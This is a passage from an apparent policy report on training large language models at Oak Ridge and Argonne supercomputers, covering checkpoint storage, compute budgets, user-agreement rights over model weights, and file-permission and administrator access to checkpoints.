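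A 70-billion-weight model such as AstroSage takes about 140 gigabytes for the weights alone and 840 gigabytes for a checkpoint from which training can resume. Kotevska and colleagues give about 130 gigabytes for one copy of a model that size. They describe the weights as 32-bit, but the figure fits 16-bit weights, since 32-bit weights would take twice as much space.

Oak Ridge allows a project 50 terabytes of shared storage, and Argonne allows 1 terabyte by default. The table shows how many resumable checkpoints of each size would fit in each allocation, whichever machine the model ran on.

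| Model | Weights only | Resumable checkpoint | Fit in 50 TB | Fit in 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5 billion | 7 GB | 42 GB | 1,190 | 23 |
| RedPajama-INCITE, 7 billion | 14 GB | 84 GB | 595 | 11 |
| AstroSage, 70 billion | 140 GB | 840 GB | 59 | 1 |
| Mula, 220 billion | 440 GB | 2.6 TB | 18 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 810 GB | 4.9 TB | 10 | 0 |
| Trillion-weight test | 2 TB | 12 TB | 4 | 0 |

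At Oak Ridge, a team with a 70-billion-parameter model can keep a resumable checkpoint from every stage of a long run without asking for more space, so it has little reason to delete old copies, and they can pile up. Argonne's default quota holds one resumable checkpoint of that model and one weights-only copy, with 20 gigabytes left over. The two rolling checkpoints that Intel's software keeps would not fit. A single resumable checkpoint of the 220-billion-parameter Mula model would not fit either, so the Mula team must have had a larger quota or used other storage.

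Smaller models can also fill a team's storage if the team keeps every checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter Mula model trained for about 635,000 steps. In one example, Vooturi and colleagues save a weights-only copy every 1,000 steps. At that rate, the Mula run would have produced about 635 copies, totaling nearly 9 terabytes. A team short of space has to ask for more, delete old copies or move them elsewhere, and each move makes another copy that somebody has to look after.

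### What a million node-hours can train

The other useful calculation is how capable a model an award could produce. Dash and colleagues give the peak speed of a Frontier GPU as 191.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With eight GPUs to a node, a million node-hours at full speed come to

1,000,000 × 8 × 3,600 × 191.5 × 10¹² ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

No training run reaches the GPUs' peak speed. In short tests, Dash and colleagues measured 38 percent of peak for a 22-billion-weight model and 32 percent for a trillion-weight one. In complete runs, the AstroSage team got about 50 trillion operations a second from each GPU, or 26 percent of peak, and the Huginn team got 52 to 64 trillion. At these rates, a million node-hours yields between 1.4 and 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴.

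A common rule of thumb, which Dash and colleagues use, is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By that rule, an award of a million node-hours could train a 70-billion-weight model from scratch on 3 to 5 trillion tokens. Singh and colleagues separately estimate from measurements that an 80-billion-weight model would need 25.5 days on 8,192 GPUs to process 2 trillion tokens. That is about 630,000 node-hours for 9.6 × 10²³ operations, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ per million node-hours, near the bottom of the range implied by the first estimate.

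Aurora's GPUs have a higher listed peak speed. *AERIS* (2025) gives a 16-bit peak of 458 trillion operations a second for each GPU, and each node has six, so the peak for a million node-hours is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The AERIS team reached more than 11 exaflops on more than 60,000 GPUs, about 40 percent of peak. If language models reached the same share, a million Aurora node-hours would supply about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That estimate is probably too high, because AERIS is a weather model and its team was competing for a prize for fast computing. On the same assumption, AuroraGPT's 3 million node-hours would supply about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations if its team spent them all on one training run.

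Commercial developers use far more computation. By the six-operations rule, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, equal to about twenty awards of a million Frontier node-hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, or about 250 such awards. Developers seldom publish these figures, so estimates for the leading models of 2026 are rough, but those models are unlikely to have used less. All the Frontier time that INCITE awarded for 2026, 37.6 million node-hours, comes to about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, around a seventh of the Grok 4 estimate. Dash and colleagues estimated that fully training their trillion-weight model would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy all of Frontier for about ten months at the speed they measured.

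An outside user could not train a rival to the leading commercial models from scratch on an ordinary award, but could adapt an existing model. Adapting Meta's model to make AstroSage took 211,000 GPU-hours, or about 26,000 node-hours if each of a node's eight GPUs counts separately. That added well under 1 percent to the computing Meta had already used to train the original model. Two typical awards from the directors' reserve at Oak Ridge, the program that leaves the thinnest public records, would be enough to produce a specialist model with 70 billion weights.

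## What the user agreements require

A team awarded time on Frontier or Aurora cannot start training until its institutions and members have accepted several legal documents. These set the price of the computing time, who owns what the team produces, how much of it must become public, and who is responsible for the account holders. None of them mentions model weights or checkpoints, so their effect on an unreleased model depends on how general terms, better suited to laboratory instruments than to AI training, apply to a file of trained parameters.

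### What a team signs

The first document is a contract between the laboratory and each team member's employer. ALCF requires a master agreement from the home institution of every member who does not work for Argonne. Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses its *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2012) for work that a team intends to publish. The agreement lasts five years and renews automatically unless either side objects, so a university that signed the 2012 text could still be working under it. The university is responsible for the acts of the people it sends. As far as the law allows, it must also compensate the laboratory and the government for harm those people cause through negligence or misconduct.

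Each researcher then personally accepts the employer's contract by signing ALCF's *Acknowledgement*. A graduate student who signs agrees to everything in the university's agreement, including its intellectual property terms, which the student may not have read. The student also certifies that they have no support from organizations on the government's sanctions lists, and must tell ALCF if they leave the university. The form commits the signer to work under a non-proprietary agreement. It has no alternative wording for confidential work, so a company that wanted to train a private model on Aurora would need different paperwork.

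Oak Ridge puts the promises individual users make in OLCF's policy guide, which every user must accept. The guide's summary of the institution's contract includes a promise to use "best efforts to publish the results" in a journal or conference proceedings. The article on publications in the 2012 contract has no such promise. Unless a university has signed a later version that includes one, the duty to publish seems to fall on its researchers personally.

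The principal investigator signs a further agreement before Oak Ridge opens any accounts for the project. OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) requires the investigator to approve each member's application, report when a member leaves, keep the work within the approved scope and report any change in scope. The laboratory also reviews the project description for export control. OLCF's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) has no stronger confidentiality terms and differs mainly in its reporting schedule, which specifies a summary of 150 to 300 words and a PowerPoint slide.

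The final clause of both versions could matter a good deal for checkpoints. In it, the investigator agrees to identify any proprietary or sensitive information that the team will bring to Oak Ridge or generate there. By signing, the investigator also consents to let employees of approved subcontractors see that information when they help the project, unless the investigator objects and names the subcontractors concerned. Those employees must protect what they see.

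Argonne National Laboratory's *Information Technology Access Agreement* (2024), which sets terms for using the computers, makes users responsible for the confidentiality of information entrusted to them and requires them to accept monitoring. It also forbids "conducting private business" and "activities for private gain". This ban is probably aimed at personal misuse, since it appears in a list of abuses that includes harassment and political activity, but read literally it would also stop a company from training a commercial model.

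In May 2026 Argonne added a page of terms for its supercomputers, the *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory's Information Technology Access Agreement* (ALCF, 2026). It makes the principal investigator, or a delegate, responsible for overseeing all of a project's users and ensuring that they follow the rules. It sets no penalty, and each user's own duties remain. In a project such as FeNNix-Bio, the Sorbonne and Qubit Pharmaceuticals would each be responsible for their own staff under their own contracts, while the investigator would have to oversee both groups.

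Oak Ridge's computer terms leave more of the risk with the user. Users set the access permissions on their own files, and OLCF accepts no liability for lost data and does not guarantee that others won't access users' data. After a person's account closes, OLCF may also give that person's data to users on "the same or similar project". A departing student's checkpoints could in principle go to a different team in the same field, although, according to another part of the policy guide, staff generally refuse to open files to anyone but their owner.

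### Free, paid and partly private use

User agreements deal at length with inventions because the Atomic Energy Act and a 1974 law on energy research give the government ownership of inventions that arise from almost any research arrangement with the department, even one in which no money changes hands. The Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities and small businesses keep inventions made with federal grants, does not cover user agreements. The department therefore gives ownership back to users through class waivers, each of which applies to a category of users.

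The Department of Energy issued two class waivers in 2008 that still shape the user agreements. The *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights* (2008) for non-proprietary facilities covers users who pay nothing and intend to publish. The other, for proprietary facilities, covers users who pay the full cost and want to keep their results private. Each came with a model contract for the laboratories to adapt. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's version for paying users is its *Proprietary User Agreement* (2010). That agreement had a ten-year term, so companies using Frontier today have probably signed a newer one.

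The Department of Energy's *Class Waiver for U.S. Industrial Users* (2014) created an intermediate arrangement for companies that win ALCC time. The main terms of the three are these:

| | Non-proprietary | Industrial waiver (ALCC) | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing time | Free | Less than full cost | Full cost, in advance |
| Open to | US and foreign institutions | Companies, mainly US-controlled, with no federal money in the project | US and foreign institutions using no federal money |
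| Research with laboratory scientists | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Inventions | User may take ownership; government gets a free license and other rights | Company owns them; no government license | User may take ownership; government license only for what becomes part of the facility |
| Data produced | Government may use and disclose it for any purpose | Company owns it | User may keep it private, but must mark it or store it in a set directory |
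| What becomes public | Project description; a report on request; researchers promise best efforts to publish | An agreed list of results and data | Project description; a non-confidential report on request |

The "other rights" over inventions are a preference for US industry and march-in rights, which let the government require an owner to license an invention to others in certain circumstances. A company or university that gets free time and takes ownership of an invention accepts both. If a federal grant pays for the user's research, the grant's terms on inventions and data replace those in Oak Ridge's non-proprietary agreement where they conflict. A university team may therefore have to read its grant rather than its user agreement to learn what rights the government has in its model.

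Users on the paid form can get limited technical support, but they cannot have a laboratory scientist as a research partner. This ban on collaboration would exclude most AI projects with 2026 INCITE awards, even if they had the money. Laboratory employees lead most of those that train large models, and a laboratory employee is a co-investigator on BioM3.

Under Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 2010 form for paying users, the government also gains unlimited rights in any technical data, even proprietary data, that the user has not removed within 30 days of the project's end. Oak Ridge's computing facility, OLCF, normally gives a finished project 30 days to retrieve its files and deletes what remains after 90. A forgotten checkpoint could therefore stay on Oak Ridge's disks for two months after its owner had lost the right to keep it secret. For projects classed as sensitive, Oak Ridge's policy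 requires a complete purge within 30 days, which would prevent this.

### Confidential work under INCITE and ALCC

In 2008, INCITE's public guidance told applicants that they would have to negotiate an agreement and pay the full cost of proprietary use, and the current rules are much the same. The patent documents describe a cheaper way for companies to keep results private. According to the Department of Energy's 2014 account, a 2007 waiver let every industrial user selected through INCITE do proprietary work without paying the full cost if it released a "meaningful list" of results and data.

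Berkeley Lab's *Designated User Facility Agreements* (2021), an internal policy, still lists an INCITE waiver among the documents it is based on. Neither that policy nor the 2014 account shows whether Oak Ridge and Argonne offer the same terms to INCITE companies today. If they do, Type One Energy could keep most of its reactor simulations private without paying the full price.

The position is clearer for ALCC, because the 2014 waiver applies to all later rounds and matches the program's current rule that companies must release some results. The department granted the waiver because many ALCC award winners were small and medium-sized businesses that needed to protect their work but could not afford full cost recovery. Oak Ridge had already tried the idea in its directors' reserve, beginning in 2009 with a one-year pilot for at most three projects. The department removed the limits in 2011,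 and by fiscal 2014 nine projects were using those terms.

To qualify automatically for the waiver, a company must be a US firm controlled by US citizens or another US entity. For a foreign-controlled company, the head of the department's computing office must find that the waiver serves US interests. That official can consider whether development and manufacturing will take place in the United States, and whether the company's home country gives Americans similar access.

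A company training an AI model can therefore get more confidentiality than a university for much the same price. A US start-up with ALCC time could train a model on Frontier, own the weights, and publish only benchmark scores if the laboratory accepted those as a meaningful list. The waiver sets no minimum for "meaningful", and the company and the laboratory's contractor negotiate it. A university with the same node-hours would have to accept the government's broad rights in its data.

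### Whether weights are data, software or an invention

The Oak Ridge National Laboratory non-proprietary agreement defines technical data as recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature", whatever its form. It excludes financial reports, cost analyses and similar administrative records. Trained weights easily fit the definition because they are recorded technical information.

Calling checkpoints software would not help a user much at Oak Ridge, although federal purchasing rules generally treat software and technical data as separate categories. The Oak Ridge agreement does not exclude software from its definition of technical data, and it lists software among its examples of proprietary technical data. NERSC's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), the equivalent contract for the department's computing centre in Berkeley, makes an exception to the government's data rights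 only for unmodified software that the user licenses from somebody else, so it does not cover weights that a team trains itself.

Weights fit the definition of an invention poorly, because patents protect things such as processes, machines and materials, not lists of numbers. The agreements cover any "invention or discovery", which is a little wider, but their rules on reports and patent applications make sense only for something patentable. A new training method could qualify. Its inventor would have six months to report it to the department and a year after that to claim ownership, and the government would receive a permanent free license to use it. Proteins that BioM3 designs might also be inventions, but the agreement would probably not cover them if researchers conceived and first tested them after the project, without using the laboratory's machines.

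The agreement also gives the government a license to reproduce, publish and use any copyrightable material that the user first produces under it, and to authorize others to do so. Weights may not be copyrightable, since US copyright requires a human author and an optimizer sets the value of each weight. Whether they are copyrightable matters little here, because the clause on technical data already grants the government rights at least as broad.

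The classification matters more for the veterans' health model. OLCF requires projects that handle health data under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, to keep that data in a separate file system that only project members can access. The policy does not mention models trained on such data, so the checkpoint gets this protection only if someone decides that it counts as regulated data. The safe choice is to treat the checkpoint exactly like patient records, because it may be able to reproduce parts of them.

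### Publishing the findings or the model

OLCF's policy guide commits users to make their "best efforts" to publish "results", and the outlets it mentions are journals and conference proceedings, which publish articles rather than files of several hundred gigabytes. A team that trains a model, measures it and publishes a paper on its performance has very likely kept this promise without releasing any weights. The guide sets no deadline, and a team can make its "best efforts" even if reviewers reject the paper.

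Oak Ridge's contract adds only small duties. Each project must supply a description the laboratory can make public and, if asked, a releasable final report. When a team collaborates with laboratory scientists, each side must show the other its draft publications 30 days before submission. NERSC's 2016 text sets the period at 14 days and applies it to all publications. Neither text requires anyone to publish data.

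By this standard, the Huginn and AstroSage teams both appear to have met their obligations with their papers alone. The contracts let the team decide whether to release a checkpoint, unless the government exercises its own rights.

### What the government could do with a checkpoint

Under the non-proprietary agreement, the government has "unlimited" rights in technical data, so it may use, copy or disclose the data for any purpose and permit others to do the same. Read literally, the text would let the department post a university's unreleased checkpoint on a public website. The government does not become the owner, and other users of the machine get no rights unless the government grants them. The team keeps the right to use the model, including commercially.

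The case for that reading is simple when a university trains a model from scratch on a free award. The team first produced the weights under the agreement, which is the test for unlimited rights. The exemption for proprietary data covers trade secrets that a user developed at private expense and outside the agreement, so the team would have trouble claiming it for weights trained on a public machine. NERSC's text explicitly forbids users to mark data they develop under the agreement as proprietary. The Department of Energy's 2008 waiver for non-proprietary users "contemplates" that all data from such work will become public. The Department of Energy (2008) also described the data from this research as publicly available when it announced the new forms.

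Oak Ridge's exemption protects technical data that embody outside trade secrets. The user's best argument is that weights trained there could embody a private dataset or a training method that the team had developed earlier with its own money. The Department of Energy's waiver for paying users supports this argument, because it lets a laboratory refuse secrecy for new data that do not embody a user's earlier proprietary data, which implies that new data sometimes can. Many university teams could not use the argument because federal grants paid for their earlier work.

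The department's expectation that all data will become public is also weaker evidence because it appears in the explanation of the waiver, not in the contract that users sign. It conflicts with how the computing centres operate, too. Ninety days after a project ends, OLCF deletes whatever data users have left behind, which it would not do if it expected to publish everything.

The government has the stronger claim to rights in a model trained from scratch, but the user has the stronger claim to possession. The agreement obliges a team to hand over data only if the proposal or its appendices specify it, or if laboratory staff need it for their work or safety. Model weights will seldom meet these conditions. This limit protects an AI team less than it protects a user of a neutron source, who can take the measurements home, because the AI team's checkpoints are already on the laboratory's disks.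 Once the team has removed its files and the centre has deleted the remaining copies, the government still has its rights but needs the team's cooperation to use them.

A company has a stronger case for treating fine-tuned weights as proprietary when the original model is private. Suppose it uploads a model that it trained elsewhere and has never released, then adapts it on Frontier under the free agreement. The original weights should qualify as proprietary if the company marks them or keeps them in a directory that the laboratory has designated for proprietary data. The exemption extends to "minor modifications" of such data, so the company can argue that the adapted weights qualify too. In the company's favor, fine-tuning may use less than 1 percent of the computing that produced the original, as it did for AstroSage. But it can also change every weight in the file, and the change may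 be what makes the model valuable. The argument would not apply to AstroSage, because anyone can download the model it started from.

The protection also expires, since Oak Ridge National Laboratory promises to keep proprietary data confidential for only three years after receiving it. If a company uploaded a private model at the start of a three-year INCITE project, the protection would end just as the project did. NERSC's terms are worse for such a company, because users bring proprietary data there at their own risk and the centre treats that data like any other technical data.

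A company that pays full cost can more easily claim its model weights as proprietary. The definition of proprietary data in Oak Ridge's paid user agreement requires private expense but omits the words "outside of this Agreement", so weights trained on Frontier can qualify. The waiver behind the agreement rested on the assumption that paying users would mostly measure materials or confirm research they had already done, and would rarely invent anything on site. An AI developer creates its valuable product, the weights, on the machine, but the wording still covers this use.

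Argonne National Laboratory has similar terms for paying users of its facilities. They can keep their results private, and the lab's *Differences between non proprietary and proprietary* describes the government's rights in their inventions as "extremely limited."

### What would settle the question

A team can reduce the uncertainty before it starts by specifying in its proposal whether the weights are a deliverable and by asking the laboratory for a proprietary directory. Its investigator can also declare the checkpoints proprietary or sensitive information and object to subcontractor access. These steps would give the user's interpretation more support, but they cannot override the contract, which prevails if it conflicts with any other document.

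Changing the contract takes longer because the article on technical data is one that a laboratory cannot alter by itself. A clause stating that weights belong to the user would need approval from one of the department's contracting officers. The model form includes a warning in capital letters that such changes "WILL LIKELY DELAY YOUR ACCESS" to the facility. Few teams will want to spend months negotiating when they have one-year awards and programs take back hours from slow starters.

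The department could answer the question for all users by revising its standard forms. Its 2008 waivers allow its lawyers to do this after consulting the program offices, without issuing new waivers. A short definition could put final weights and intermediate checkpoints in a separate category, with a rule on who may disclose them and when. The 2008 waiver for non-proprietary users also provides for moving institutions with older master agreements to a new form when the department requires a substantive change, so the definition could apply to universities that signed years ago.

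A question the agreements leave open would have to be settled through a dispute. Disputes go first to a laboratory ombudsman, then to a mediator and a neutral evaluator whose decision is nonbinding, and finally to the contracting officer or a court. A university would probably go that far only if the government had disclosed a checkpoint or was about to, and by then a ruling might come too late to keep the model private.

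## Who can open a checkpoint file under the documented settings

File permissions and administrator rights determine who can copy a model. Both computing centres publish their default settings and their rules for staff, so a reader can trace a checkpoint from when a training job saves it until the centre deletes it. For example, a university team training a 70-billion-weight model that it wants to keep private for now would save resumable checkpoints of about 840 gigabytes each.

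Published policies describe rules, not practice, and outsiders can't see whether a given team changed the defaults. Policy pages also go out of date. The policy guide on OLCF's main website sets a limit of 14 days before files in a member's private work folder are automatically deleted, and a limit of 10 terabytes on the folder. The newer guide on OLCF's documentation site allows 90 days and 50 terabytes. OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers*, which is more recent still, gives the same two figures, so they are the ones to use.

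### How file permissions work

Frontier and Aurora both run Linux, which gives every file and folder an owner, a group and a three-digit permission code. The first digit applies to the owner, the second to members of the group, and the third to every other account on the system. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted, with 4 for reading, 2 for changing, and 1 for executing, which for a folder means entering it. A 7 gives all three permissions, a 5 on a folder allows reading and entering, and a 0 allows nothing.

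To open a file, an account needs permission to read it and to enter every folder above it. One closed folder therefore keeps outsiders from opening anything inside, even world-readable files, which any account could otherwise read. The protection ends if somebody copies such a file into an open folder.

### Saving a checkpoint on Frontier

A training job can first write its checkpoint to drives inside the nodes. Each Frontier node has two drives totaling 3.5 terabytes, which appear to the job as a folder under the user's own name. Zimmer (2023), in *Frontier NVMe*, reports that they write about 4 gigabytes a second. A job on 128 nodes could save our team's 840 gigabytes in under two seconds, putting less than 7 gigabytes on each node. The next job may run on different nodes, so the team has to copy the pieces to shared storage.

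Orion, a 679-petabyte file system, is the shared storage for all of Frontier's ordinary projects. Most projects have three kinds of work folder on it. A Member Work folder has the code 700, so only one member can open it. The Project Work folder has the code 770, so every project member can read, change and delete what is in it. World Work has the code 775, which lets every account on the system enter and read. A file in World Work can have a stricter code of its own, but teams normally put files there to share them with other projects.

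According to the older version of the policy guide, members can open their Member Work folders to colleagues on the project, but the folder above blocks everyone else, and members cannot change that. If Orion still works this way, a careless command in a private folder could expose a checkpoint to the rest of the team but not to other users of the system.

Our team would probably keep its checkpoints in Project Work, because several people need to be able to restart a month-long run. The code 770 gives everyone on the team the same access, so a co-investigator abroad who only wants to see the test scores can copy the model, just as an engineer who runs the jobs can. The team could limit a subfolder to fewer readers, but it would have to do so itself, and anyone left out could no longer restart the run.

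Access therefore depends on the list of members as much as on the permission code. If the principal investigator fails to report that a student has left, the former student could log in and copy the latest checkpoint until another rule ends that access. OLCF disables accounts that go unused for six months and makes every user reapply each year.

File and job names can also reveal information about a model. OLCF forbids sensitive information in file names, job names, environment variables and batch scripts because this text is unencrypted. A job called "70b-chat-step-400000" would show the model's size, purpose and progress to anyone who saw it in a list, even if the checkpoint was well protected.

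Not every project gets a World Work folder. Oak Ridge reviews each project for export control. Based on that review, Fuson's slides for an OLCF user meeting divide ordinary Frontier projects into those without export restrictions, which may share files with other projects and use the long-term archive, and those with limited restrictions, which may do neither. Our team's model would have the tighter settings only if the review put the project in the restricted category, and wanting to keep a model private is not a reason for that classification.

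### Copies in the archive

OLCF does not back up Orion, and it continuously deletes files that nobody has read or changed for 90 days. Reading a file restarts its 90 days, so the policy never deletes a checkpoint that a test script opens every month. A forgotten early checkpoint is deleted after three months, which helps secrecy but hinders a team that wants to study how its model changed.

Teams that want to keep old checkpoints can copy them to Kronos, a storage system that opened when Oak Ridge closed its previous archive in January 2025. Each eligible project has 200 terabytes there, enough for more than 200 of our team's full checkpoints. Kronos does not delete files while a project is running, and it automatically copies files of up to 45 terabytes to tape. A checkpoint that the team deletes from disk may therefore remain on tape for a while.

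Kronos also has the least clear documented permissions. OLCF's summary table lists its shared project folder as 770, but the same page later lists it as 755. Under 755, any Oak Ridge user who could reach Kronos could enter the folder and read the world-readable files in it. The parent folder can't keep outsiders out, because they have to pass through it to reach the project's world-shared archive.

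The 755 setting is probably a mistake. The root account owns this folder, and 755 lets only the owner add files, so the project's own members couldn't store anything in it. Our team should still check by listing the folder's permissions, which takes a few seconds.

Many teams move large files with Globus, a web service for transfers between institutions. Globus does not preserve permissions, and every file it delivers to Oak Ridge is readable by its owner, its group and everyone else. If our team makes a checkpoint readable by only one person, sends it to Kronos through Globus and later brings it back, the copy on Orion will be world-readable, and only the permissions on its folder will keep other projects out.

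Small models can end up in more places. A user's 50-gigabyte home folder can easily hold just the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. OLCF takes hourly, daily and weekly snapshots of home folders, so deleting the file does not immediately remove every copy. Users can also ask for a public web folder of up to 5 gigabytes, which is big enough for the weights of a model with about 2 billion parameters.

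### Administrators, vendors and the investigator

Permission codes do not restrict administrators. Some OLCF employees and authorized vendor personnel have root access, which lets them open any file on any OLCF system and log in as any user. Orion is an HPE product, so the vendor personnel may include HPE engineers. The policy doesn't limit how many people can have root access or require them to be cleared for a particular project's data.

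OLCF's safeguard here is a rule of conduct under which staff should not discuss a user's data with unauthorized people and should give access only to the file's owner. The guide makes exceptions when the owner asks for a transfer and when staff suspect misuse, a crime or a security violation. NCCS, the National Center for Computational Sciences at Oak Ridge, also has a cybersecurity team that monitors its systems around the clock. This monitoring might catch an intruder who takes over an administrator's account, but it would be less likely to catch an administrator who copies a file during routine maintenance.

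Files in a member's private folders are still project data, and the principal investigator can ask OLCF to reassign them to another user. A student's best checkpoint is therefore still within the investigator's reach even in a folder with the code 700. But the same guide tells staff not to override a member's permissions just so that the investigator can read the files, and it advises investigators to agree on permissions with their teams in advance. These rules may mean that an investigator can request a formal change of owner, for example when a student leaves, but not quiet access to a current member's files, though the guide does not say so explicitly.

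### Oak Ridge's rules for sensitive data

The default settings suit teams that plan to publish. OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) cover work that is neither fundamental research nor publicly available. They define sensitive data as code or data that is proprietary, export-controlled or intellectual property. A company's unreleased checkpoint clearly fits this definition.

Our university team may well regard its weights as intellectual property, but under the free user agreement it would struggle to claim them as proprietary. Read literally, the rules would cover nearly all unpublished research code on Frontier, which cannot be the intention. In practice they probably apply to projects that declare sensitive data or that Oak Ridge identifies in its review, and OLCF gives those projects further instructions. A team that declares no sensitive data will most likely get the ordinary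 settings.

Users who sign the rules may keep sensitive files only in storage set aside for their project or in their own scratch space, not in their home folders, and they must never make those files world-readable. They must encrypt transfers in and out using the standard tools scp or sftp. The owner of the information, not the laboratory, must make sure that everyone who sees it is authorized. Each signature is valid for one year.

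The rules allow sensitive jobs to run at the same time as other users' jobs, and OLCF warns that foreign nationals may be logged in while a sensitive job is running. The system restricts each user to their own part of the machine. A project can request a reservation to have the machine to itself, but OLCF then charges it for the full system. That is about 226,000 node-hours a day, which would use up an average INCITE award in a little over three days.

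A reservation would keep other people's jobs off the nodes while the model was training, but the checkpoints would still be on Orion, which users can also reach through the centre's data transfer nodes.

When a team no longer needs sensitive data, it has 30 days to wipe it. Ordinary deletion removes a file from the directory but can leave its contents on the disk until something overwrites them. OLCF therefore requires an approved program, BCWipe, which overwrites the file with set patterns and random data. But OLCF told users that secure deletion from its old tape archive was impossible because the data passed through so many disks, tapes and servers. It relied instead on locked cabinets and on degaussing, which magnetically erases tapes and disks when they leave the system.

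The 2024 rules also included a warning not to keep sensitive data in that archive for long. Those rules predate Kronos, and some of their folder names and deletion periods are out of date. But Kronos also writes to tape, so our team would be wise to assume the warning still applies.

### The protected enclave

Some data needs more protection than strict permissions provide. In *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021), OLCF announced a way to process health records, other personal information and data covered by US arms regulations on its supercomputers. The framework grew out of work on records from the Million Veteran Program, a Department of Veterans Affairs research project. OLCF now offers it on Frontier.

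OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)* describes how a protected project works. Members have a separate account for each project and connect only from internet addresses that OLCF has approved. They log in through separate nodes that cannot reach the internet. Their files are on Arx, a separate file system that ordinary Frontier users cannot see. The scheduler reboots the compute nodes before and after each protected job, and during the job the nodes connect to Arx but not to Orion.

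Arx is the only shared storage that a training job inside the enclave can save to, so its checkpoints stay with the protected data even if nobody has decided whether model weights count as health information. That decision is needed only when somebody wants to copy the model out. The veterans' health model is the obvious candidate for this arrangement on Frontier, given the framework's origins.

Arx also removes several ways an ordinary project can expose a file by accident. It has no world-shared folders and no archive, and if a user changes the permissions on a home folder, the system resets them to 700. Teams that need outside software can have a partner project that builds it on the ordinary side of Frontier and places it in a folder the enclave can read but not write to, so a checkpoint can't leave by this route.

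The enclave is open to "other types of data that require privacy", so a company might be able to use it for an unreleased commercial model, though OLCF does not list model weights among its examples. The drawbacks would include slower job starts, no backups and more work to install software. As documented, none of these restrictions apply to administrators with root access.

### Saving a checkpoint on Aurora

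Aurora has two places to store a large checkpoint. The faster is DAOS, a 230-petabyte storage system that ALCF's *DAOS Architecture* recommends for checkpointing, among other uses. Teams must request space there and typically ask for 100 terabytes or more. ALCF then gives each project its own pool, a block of storage that no other project shares. A pool this large could explain how Intel's Mula team stored checkpoints too big for Argonne's default quota.

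DAOS also has the clearest access rules at Argonne. Slides from ALCF (2023) on Sunspot, a small test version of Aurora, describe a plan to give each project one pool, with an access list that admits only project members. Sunspot followed the plan for Aurora, and ALCF's *DAOS INCITE training* (2025) calls a pool a private partition. But ALCF still describes the DAOS installation as a test configuration and warns that it will eventually erase the data when it moves to a larger one. Our team could save its frequent checkpoints on DAOS, but it should keep the important ones elsewhere.

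Checkpoints from Aurora would normally be stored on Flare, the file system where Aurora projects keep their output. ALCF's *Data Policy* warns users that "the default permissions and umasks are group and world readable". A umask is a setting that removes permissions from each new file. Argonne's default does not remove read permission, so unless our team changes it, every new checkpoint will have permissions that let any account on the system read it.

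Whether outsiders could open these files depends on the permissions on the project's top-level folder, which the documentation does not make clear. The same policy describes project space as accessible to team members with ALCF accounts, which suggests a closed folder, but it gives no permission code for that folder. It also warns that ALCF cannot protect its systems "at a partitioned level" and that users must provide whatever security they need.

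According to ALCF's guide to its file systems, an owner who wants to share anything in a home folder must first open the top-level folder to other users, so home folders start out closed. The guide has no equivalent instruction for project folders. If project folders are closed to everyone outside the group, the world-readable files inside are safe. If they are open, any Aurora user could copy our team's checkpoints.

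Someone with an Aurora account could find out by listing the permissions of one project folder. Meanwhile, a team can change its umask so that new files are closed to other users, correct the permissions on its existing files, and keep its checkpoints in a subfolder with permission code 770. This takes a few minutes, but a graduate student setting up a first training run may not think to do it.

Group membership is also easier to delegate at Argonne. ALCF lets an investigator name proxies, who can add or renew project members. The person deciding who can read the checkpoints may therefore be a postdoctoral researcher who handles the project's paperwork.

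### Root access and encryption at Argonne

Argonne's administrators have much the same powers as Oak Ridge's. They can open or copy any file and take on any user's identity. ALCF's staff do not look at project data unless the investigator or a member asks for help with a problem. The policy also includes a statement that is not in Oak Ridge's guide: "There is no audit trail for access, touching, or moving data".

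The sentence comes from a passage on staff with root access, but it may also describe access by ordinary users. Either way, if one of our team's checkpoints turned up on another company's servers, ALCF could have trouble establishing whether an administrator had copied it. File systems usually record when someone last opened a file, and ALCF uses these timestamps to find inactive shared projects. A timestamp doesn't identify who opened the file, and the next access overwrites it. Oak Ridge's rules say that OLCF may record and audit users' actions, which is some evidence of better records there but doesn't establish that OLCF logs every file someone reads.

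ALCF also keeps copies of the output and error logs from every job and may read them to work out why a job failed. Training programs usually print the model's settings and its training error at regular intervals. Staff could therefore learn a lot about a private model without opening a checkpoint, and deleting the checkpoint would not remove the logs.

ALCF does not encrypt data at rest, so its disks hold files in readable form. Encryption at rest protects mainly against someone who steals a drive or finds one that the laboratory failed to erase. It would do little against a logged-in user with permission to read the file, because the system decrypts the data for that user automatically. Oak Ridge's rules for sensitive data require encryption in transit but not on disk.

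Our team could encrypt its own checkpoints and keep the key elsewhere. This would protect old checkpoints against other users, stolen drives and administrators who copied files. The latest checkpoint would be less protected because the next job has to decrypt it, and an administrator who can act as the user could read the key or the weights while the job was running. Encrypting hundreds of gigabytes would also make every save take longer, and a team that lost its key could not recover the model from the encrypted checkpoints.

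Files copied off the system over SSH, the standard secure connection, are encrypted in transit. Globus encrypts the login but by default not the file itself, so a user who moves a checkpoint to a university cluster with Globus has to select encryption for that transfer.

### Sharing with people who have no account

Argonne makes it easy for investigators to share data with outsiders. ALCF's *Sharing Data on Eagle Using Globus Guest Collections* explains how an investigator can open a project folder to collaborators who have no ALCF account, or to the public with no login required. Eagle is the project storage for Polaris, not Aurora, but AuroraGPT and BioM3 have time on both machines, so copies of their models may well be on Eagle. The data policy also lists Flare among the file systems with community sharing, although the instructions cover only Eagle.

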